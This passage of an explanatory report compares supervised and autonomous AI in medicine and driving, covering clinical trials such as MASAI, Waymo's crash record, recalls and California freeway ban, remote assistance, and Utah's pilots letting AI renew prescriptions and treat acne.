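| Clinician opens it | 80% | 720 |
| Clinician believes it | 80% | 576 |
| Clinician acts on it fully | 70% | 403 |
| Action changes the measured outcome | 10% | 40 |

If every clinician in this example opened the advice, the number of recommendations that change the measured outcome would rise from 40 to 50. Better coaching or software design can therefore matter as much as a more accurate model. But even if clinicians followed all 1,000 recommendations, only 100 would change the outcome.

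A system that acted alone would avoid the losses that occur when clinicians don't open, believe or follow its advice, but no clinician would be there to stop its mistakes. The panel considered 42 of the 1,000 red warnings at Penda somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The trial cannot show whether clinicians prevented more harm by rejecting bad advice than they caused by rejecting good advice, because no group of patients received care from the AI alone. Like most trials of decision support, it tested for augmentation, not synergy. AI Consult also depended on clinicians to examine patients and record what they found, so a fully automated service would need another way to do both.

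### Changing who reads the scans

The tools described so far gave clinicians something extra to consider but left them responsible for every case. The MASAI trial in Sweden changed how radiologists divided their work. In standard breast cancer screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the trial's AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and highlighted suspicious areas for them. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard screening.

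The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of cancers found at screening and the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew afterwards. The cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

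| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also needed 44 per cent fewer readings, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, the AI group averaged about 1.12, so most women in that group had only one reader.

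The trial mainly aimed to check that this saving did not lead to more missed cancers. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so they narrowly succeeded. ecancer attributes the 12 per cent reduction to AI, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. AuntMinnieEurope's headline gives the opposite impression, although its article calls the number of interval cancers comparable.

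Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, most of the additional ones would probably have gone undetected for at least two years under standard screening. Finding them earlier may save lives if they are dangerous, but some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many are of each kind. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers and fewer larger ones, which is encouraging, but the researchers report these differences only descriptively.

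MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most women without making screening less accurate. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that AI can replace both readers. The AI both sorted the mammograms and highlighted suspicious areas, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Still, the sorting saved work without relying on radiologists to open a recommendation or agree with it. MASAI also directly measured the result of reading the mammograms, whereas the Penda trial measured recoveries, which depended on many other things.

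### Whether clinicians lose skill

The 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland raised the possibility that routine use of AI makes doctors worse at working without it. But the study was observational, and differences between the patients or other changes at the clinics, such as a heavier workload, could also explain why doctors found fewer growths. A comparison with similar clinics that had not introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

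Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their tool. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the program's first response in any category was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the AI group. It stayed between 45 and 50 per cent in the control group, so a general improvement at the clinics is unlikely to explain the fall. But the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoided red responses, and they knew that the program was checking their work. Those who left the most warnings unresolved did not improve.

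AI Consult gives feedback on decisions that clinicians have already written down, so clinicians have to think about the case first. Colonoscopy software highlights possible growths while the doctor is still looking, which may give the doctor less practice at finding them. This difference could explain why clinicians seemed to learn from AI Consult while the colonoscopy software may have weakened doctors' skills, but the studies also differed in their tasks, clinicians and length.

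A better test would be to take the tool away from a random half of its experienced users for several weeks and compare them with clinicians who had never used it. Penda could still collect the AI's assessments during that time, because AI Consult can record its warnings without displaying them.

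## Supervised and driverless cars on public roads

Driving provides better evidence than the clinical trials about what happens when nobody checks each decision, because cars with nobody in the driver's seat now share the roads with cars in which a driver supervises software that steers and brakes.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for vehicles, divides driving automation into six levels in its standard *J3016*.

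| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and corrects mistakes |
| 3 | Drives within an operating domain | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within an operating domain and brings the car to a safe stop if it can't continue | Rides as a passenger |
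| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Rides as a passenger |

The levels describe how a car and a person divide the work, not how well the car drives. A level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, may work on almost any road and go for hours without a mistake, but the driver still has to notice when it makes one. A level 4 system may work in only a few cities, but it has to deal with its own failures there, if only by pulling over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service at level 4.

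Level 3 is a compromise that few companies have adopted. A California State Assembly document mentions one company with a permit to deploy a level 3 car, which requires a human operator, in the state. A United Nations regulation gives the driver of a level 3 car at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 270 metres in that time.

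### Why supervising a car is difficult

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained, mainly with industrial plants and aircraft in mind, why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its work. Designers automate the parts of a task that they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at both. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The skill needed to take over fades without practice, and machines tend to fail in abnormal conditions, when the operator needs that skill most.

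A more reliable supervised car can be more dangerous if its driver pays less attention. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learned to expect mistakes, misses one in 1,000. An uncorrected mistake then occurs every 100,000 miles. A better car makes a serious mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has stopped paying close attention and misses one in five, so an uncorrected mistake occurs every 50,000 miles. A car that made a serious mistake only every million miles would be safer than either, even if its driver caught none of them. These invented figures show why the risk may be greatest when a system is reliable enough that drivers trust it but still makes too many mistakes to go unsupervised.

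A supervising driver also has very little time to intervene. Someone who sees a stopped lorry ahead cannot tell whether the car has detected it until the car should have started braking, and by then only a second or two may be left.

Crash investigations confirm that some drivers do not watch the road. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. But these crashes cannot show how often supervising drivers prevented a crash, or whether cars with Autopilot crash more often than others.

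In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation. It found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevented. The systems were older and simpler than those now on sale. Still, if a supervising driver and a machine reliably corrected each other's mistakes, some benefit should have appeared.

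Another 2024 study by the Institute suggests why it did not. Fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with the system on. The system gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Over the month they responded more quickly, usually by nudging the steering wheel, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things. They seem to have learned to satisfy the warnings rather than to supervise the car.

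Better driver monitoring may help. In 2024 the Institute rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 partially automated systems as poor and only one as acceptable. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but it is much harder to detect one who is facing the road and thinking about something else.

Paying someone to supervise does not fully solve the problem either. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee behind the wheel, whose job was to step in when the software failed, was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a person crossing the road.

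### Waymo's safety record

Waymo addresses the problem of inattentive supervisors by removing the driver. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer injuring a pedestrian.

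These percentages depend on the human benchmark, which Waymo's researchers calculate. Kusano and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divide the number of crashes that police recorded in the areas where Waymo operates by the miles people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and the types of road that the driverless cars used, which in that paper were surface streets and not freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy central streets have more crashes per mile. The data on Waymo's own crashes come from the reports that NHTSA requires companies to file. Both counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

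People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers raise the human crash rate to compensate. NHTSA has estimated that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. If the police recorded 68 injury crashes over some distance, the benchmark would be 100, and a fleet with 18 over the same distance would have 82 per cent fewer. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent (1 − 18/68), so Waymo would still have a large advantage.

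Some of the reduction in injuries may also be due to empty seats instead of better driving. A car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that 47.9 per cent of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without a rider. Empty seats cannot explain the result for pedestrians, who are in as much danger from an empty car as from a full one.

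Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they do not depend on police records. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The study is not independent, since Waymo took part, but it suggests that the advantage is not just due to old cars in the human benchmark.

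Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles from a few years ago may reveal little about the cars on the road today. This is a fair objection to any total accumulated over years. Recent collision figures from California are reassuring, though. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data. The count includes any contact, however minor.

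Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. If that means ten times safer, Waymo would pass on serious-injury crashes, which a 95 per cent reduction makes 20 times rarer, but fail on injury crashes, which an 82 per cent reduction makes about five and a half times rarer. A tenfold test may be a good guide to what the public will accept, but it would be much stricter than necessary if the aim of replacing human drivers is to reduce injuries.

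The record is still too short to show how often the cars are in fatal crashes. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce only three or four deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes, such as one in 2025 when a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles, including an empty Waymo, so a convincing comparison will need more than 275 million miles.

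Crash statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. Such mistakes were the main reason regulators took Waymo off California's freeways.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo started offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to submit to NHTSA. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

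Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. For these cars, a recall usually means a software update. This one was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones more priority over other hazards, and slow the cars down when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all of the affected cars had the update by 29 June. It gradually brought back passenger trips from late July.

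The update did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software again to reduce how often its cars encountered closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). These appear to be the three cars that drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, although Sataua dates that incident to 5 November.

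About a day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind two California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually so that people can remove debris or deal with an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo tried to overtake in the fast lane, and when an officer swerved to block it, the car tried to go around (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

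On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones containing workers and equipment (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The department let Waymo keep its permit but added a freeway restriction, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Waymo continued to carry passengers on other roads.

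Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had been offering them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy, so it temporarily kept the cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents with closed lanes. The second recall concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily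 blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

### Cones, police cars and hand signals

In each of these incidents, the car had to interpret several sources of information together, and one source made the usual interpretation of another wrong.

| Source | Usual meaning | What changes it | Meaning in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty lane | There is room to move over | A line of cones along its edge | The lane is closed, and people may be working in it |
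| A gap wide enough for a car | The car can drive through | Cones on either side, in a line | The gap is part of a barrier |
| A slow vehicle ahead | Overtake if another lane is free | It is a police car moving across the lanes | Stay behind, even if a lane is free |
| A green light | Go | An officer signalling to stop | Wait |
| No officer in view | Obey the traffic lights | An officer was there a moment ago, and a van is in the way | The last signal still applies |

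These interactions reverse the meaning of a source rather than only strengthening or weakening it, so an additive formula would handle them badly. The case in the last row also requires memory, because what the car can see at that moment is not enough to decide what it should do.

Each combination is simple enough to describe in one line, though, and a learning system with enough suitable examples could represent it. NHTSA's report on the May incidents attributes them more specifically to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a mistake in analysing the scene. A car with the wrong priorities might recognise the zone and still enter it to avoid, say, a vehicle drifting into its lane. The two faults need different repairs, which may help to explain why one update was not enough.

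School buses have caused a similar problem on ordinary streets. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to, and then moved off before the lights stopped flashing. According to the report, Waymo had designed the system to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles. If that was the cause, a rule that makes sense when an ambulance needs to pass led the cars to do the wrong thing beside a bus. Waymo updated its software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the update, and NHTSA began investigating nearly 3,000 vehicles in November 2026.

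People found the traffic break much easier. Hogan had never heard of one before meeting it in California and was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind because a police officer swerving across the road probably did not want to be passed. Hogan was using general knowledge about people to handle a new situation, and argues that much of driving is social in this way. For example, drivers wave each other through junctions and look at pedestrians' faces to judge what they will do.

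However, nobody has shown that Waymo enters closed lanes more often than people do. Human drivers also go through cones, and crashes in American work zones kill around 900 people a year. Waymo's 11 incidents took place over 40 days, during which it would have driven more than 14 million miles in California alone at its third-quarter rate. That works out to less than one incident per million miles. A more useful rate would divide the incidents by the number of closures the cars encountered, since road workers want to know how likely an approaching Waymo is to stay out of the closed lane. Neither the company's headline figures nor the recall reports include that rate for Waymo or for human drivers.

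The failures were also similar to one another, a disadvantage of automation that average crash rates don't show. Thousands of cars running the same software may all misread a row of cones, as seven did on the same day in May, whereas one person's mistake doesn't affect drivers elsewhere. Shared software also lets a company correct thousands of cars within days, provided the correction works.

### What remote assistants do

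Waymo's driverless cars can request help from remote staff, who can view the cars' camera feeds. Waymo said in 2024 that the staff can tell a car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. They do not steer or brake. The car's software stays in control and can reject a proposed path if, for example, a cyclist is in the way.

This division of work makes sense because sending video to an office and instructions back to the car takes time. A car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly seven metres in half a second, so a remote driver with that much delay would be braking in response to a pedestrian's earlier position. Advice about which lane is closed is still useful after the same delay.

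Hubbard reports that remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about four per 100 rides. The figure covers stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answered while a car was moving.

Remote assistance takes little labour. If each stop took two minutes of someone's time, the total would be about 5,400 hours. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would have needed 2.2 million hours to drive the 33.3 million miles that the cars covered, so remote assistance would take about a quarter of one per cent as much time. The two minutes and the average speed are guesses, but even at 20 minutes a stop the share would be under 3 per cent. A level 2 car saves the driver no time, because the driver has to watch for the whole journey.

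Remote assistants also avoid part of the problem that Bainbridge described. They don't have to watch an uneventful road, since the car alerts them when something happens. They still have to work out what is going on in the middle of a journey, but they have time to do so if the car has stopped in a quiet street.

Remote assistance is harder to use on freeways. A car that cannot interpret a junction can usually stop and wait for remote staff to respond, which is a reasonable default, but stopping in a freeway lane where other cars are travelling at 65 miles an hour is dangerous. Waymo's remedy in the summer gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had already entered a freeway construction zone. Assistance can prevent the car from entering by mistake only if the car detects that it needs help, and a car that has not recognised the construction zone will not request it.

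The same weakness can make a default action dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a collision, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car. Cruise later lost its state permits for driverless cars.

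Reimer says of services such as Waymo's that "It is not autonomous driving", because people do so much behind the scenes. Whether this is right depends on whether the task is the whole service or a single ride. The whole service is partially automated, since staff in California alone helped with particular situations about 1,750 times a day. But at four stops per 100 rides, the great majority of rides must have finished without a stop. As far as the figures show, nobody decided what the car should do on those rides, so they were fully automated within the operating domain. These rides are enough to refute the claim that only people can drive in city traffic, including the 2004 prediction about left turns. They do not show that Waymo could run the whole service without its remote staff, because the rides that needed help were probably the harder ones.

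### Restricting the domain instead of adding a driver

After the November incidents, California restricted where Waymo's cars could go, although it could have required a supervising driver in every car. Waymo had already responded to another problem by restricting its service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while working on a permanent remedy.

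Restricting the domain has a clear advantage over supervision because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane, however rare such closures are. The restriction can also be temporary and local. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless cars to leave an area and stay out until an emergency ends. The rules also set new standards for remote staff.

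A broad restriction also removes journeys that the cars could have made safely, since most freeway driving involves no cones or police blockades. Hubbard found that Waymo's rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, when freeway trips were suspended or only starting to return, and rose to about 357,000 in September. Summer demand may account for some of the difference. Passengers who lose a freeway trip may also take a human-driven car instead, which could be more dangerous. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it doesn't show whether this is true on freeways.

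A restriction also works only when somebody can describe the dangerous cases in advance and the car can avoid them. Freeways are on the map, forecasts warn of most floods, and highway departments know where they have planned construction. But an officer may start directing traffic at any junction, and a school bus may stop on almost any residential street. Waymo could avoid these cases only by withdrawing from the streets where its passengers live, so it has to rely on better software, and on remote staff if the car detects that it needs help.

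Waymo still uses specialists as supervising drivers, but only to test its cars on freeways where California's ban on driverless operation does not apply. A specialist who is paid to watch and expects the software to make mistakes is probably a better supervisor than a car owner on the way home from work. But a taxi company that put a specialist in every car would be paying for a driver again, and would still face the problem Bainbridge identified.

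## Medical systems that act without a doctor's prior approval

Medical regulators can also restrict a system's operating domain by limiting which patients it may assess and what it may do for them. Within such limits, a few systems in the United States are allowed to make medical decisions without a doctor's prior approval. The oldest of them screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

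Diabetes can cause retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Untreated retinopathy can lead to blindness, and people often notice no symptoms until it is advanced, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first system that could screen for retinopathy without a specialist interpreting the images of the eye.

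Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software advises seeing an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or returning in 12 months if it doesn't. Patients whose photographs are too poor to analyse also need to see a specialist. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and excludes people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. The software does not look for other eye diseases or choose a treatment, so it fully automates the screening but only part of the patient's eye care.

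Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. It detected 87.2 per cent of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. If a clinic screened 1,000 people and 200 of them had the disease, the system would refer about 174 of the 200, miss about 26, and refer about 74 people who don't need a specialist.

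Missing 26 people is less serious than it sounds, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and they should be examined again in a year. Many people would otherwise not be examined at all. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 patients aged 8 to 21. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination at their diabetes clinic. Only 22 per cent of the group given the usual referral to a specialist completed one within six months.

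Clinics have been slow to adopt such systems, although the FDA has since authorised several competitors. Wu and colleagues (2023) counted about 15,000 American insurance claims for AI eye screening up to mid-2023, or roughly one for every 2,500 people with diabetes. The count excludes examinations that clinics did not bill separately, and use has probably grown since. A clinic needs a camera and someone to operate it, and may not recover the cost if it has few diabetic patients.

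### Prescription refills in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting AI issue prescriptions. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for one company if the agency in charge of those rules agrees. The office's pilot with Doctronic, a telehealth company, began in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's system renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, mostly common drugs for long-term conditions, and included no controlled substances.

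A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent medical events. The case goes to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case is too complex, falls outside clinical guidelines or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any refill to one.

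Doctors initially approve every refill before it reaches a pharmacy. The agreement required this for the first 250 patients, but the state later changed the requirement to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the original rule, 240 refills of blood pressure tablets and ten of an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) could have ended prior review for both. After this stage, the system can send refills directly to pharmacies. Doctors review the next 1,000 patients' cases after the refills are sent, and then between 5 and 10 per cent of refills each month.

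The early results are reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Where the system and a doctor disagreed, Doctronic's analysis rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the state's medical board add that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious.

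These results come from a period when doctors approved every refill, so they don't show what happens without that approval. The samples are also too small to rule out rare dangerous errors. If the system made a serious error in one refill per 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 78 per cent in the first 250 refills and 29 per cent in 1,250. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to automated refills soon.

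### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI can also diagnose a condition and choose the first treatment. Adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system scores the severity of the acne and, if appropriate, prescribes one of eight topical treatments.

The system has to block or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drugs. Patients can also contact a doctor through the app at no extra cost.

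News reports gave different impressions of how much doctors would be involved. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) announced prescriptions "without direct human oversight", while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) described doctors taking part at every stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to the safety protocol that the state approved. According to the state's published account, the protocol requires doctors to review every case at first, but this requirement ends if the pilot goes well.

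| | Doctronic refills | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every case first | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

To advance to the next stage, Nolla's system must agree with doctors in at least 95 per cent of cases and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. In the last stage, doctors review a sample of cases and every case that involves a side effect or a handover. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampling could not begin before late December 2026, even if the pilot opened on the day Nolla announced it. No results are available yet.

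In both pilots, a pharmacist still dispenses each prescription and can question or stop it. This is a weaker check than a doctor's approval because the pharmacist has not assessed the patient.

### The number of sources or the cost of error

The three tasks have a good deal in common.

| Task | Information | Possible actions | Usual harm from an error | Route to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Photographs of the retina | Refer, or screen again in a year | Later treatment, or a needless visit | Referral to a specialist |
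| Refills | Bottle label, pharmacy records, patient's answers | Renew or hand over | Depends heavily on the drug | Doctronic's telehealth doctors |
| Acne | Face scan, patient's answers | One of eight treatments, or hand over | Irritated or dry skin | Message through the app |

The number of information sources does not seem to determine where regulators allow autonomy. Utah authorised prescription refills before acne treatment, although refills rely on more sources. A refill system must consider a patient's other medicines, allergies and symptoms together, and some of these interact. Utah's office says it chose refills because the task was narrow and the safety question was easy to state.

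A better test is to compare decisions that use the same information but differ in how much harm an error could do. Nolla's system may prescribe creams but not isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, although a face scan and questionnaire would be available for both. Doctronic's system asks about the same kinds of information for every drug, but the state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can itself cause dangerous ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also proposed questions about bleeding before any refill of three drugs that prevent clots, and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

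The required level of agreement with doctors is lower for acne treatment than for psychiatric refills. A third company, Legion Health, is piloting a system for these refills. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, the system must agree with doctors in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. The standard for acne is 95 per cent, even though choosing a first treatment involves more decisions than renewing one.

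The consequences of error therefore explain Utah's choices better than the number of sources does. The office's stated policy is also to be less willing to test a use where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. But the two explanations partly overlap. Some drugs are risky to renew because the right answer depends on a blood test that the system may not have. The office claimed that Doctronic's list excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memo proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

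The office admitted that full medical records matter most for long-term conditions. It still decided to encourage patients to share their records rather than require them to, arguing that the drugs for which records mattered most were already off the list. In effect, it accepted a system with less information where it expected errors to be mild.

Driverless cars are an exception, since regulators let them act alone although their errors can kill. A person can't approve each movement of a car in traffic the way a doctor can approve a refill hours after the patient requests it. Whether a system may act alone therefore depends on the consequences of waiting for a person's decision as well as the consequences of an error.

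These comparisons explain what regulators permit and don't measure what algorithms can do. Microsoft's system diagnosed difficult simulated cases more accurately than physicians did, but a regulator would need evidence about patients' outcomes before letting it treat people.

### Federal rules on medical software

American law gives companies a reason to keep a doctor in the decision even if the doctor doesn't improve accuracy. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so its developer does not need the FDA's authorisation. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026, and some software can now offer a doctor a single recommendation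 if only one option is clinically appropriate.

A company can therefore face much heavier regulation if it removes the doctor from the decision. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators, makes a similar distinction in its model law, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Under this law, software that only advises a clinician who remains responsible for the decision would not count as a clinical AI service.

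The FDA reviewed the eye-screening system. Utah's agreements waive only state rules, and there is disagreement over whether Doctronic's system also needs federal authorisation. Doctronic regards the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts told the Associated Press that it falls under the FDA's jurisdiction. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for authorisation. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

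### Doctors' objections and the replies

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. When the Doctronic pilot became public, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physicians' input posed serious risks to patients and doctors. However, the AMA does not reject every autonomous system. It maintains the billing code that clinics use for AI eye screening, and its policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail.

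Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They had learned of the agreement only after it was in place, and were concerned about drugs with side effects or interactions. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that doctors' review becomes occasional as such pilots advance.

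The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This was a good answer about the pilot's safety in April, but not about later stages, because the pilot is meant to test whether that review can stop. The state has since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board.

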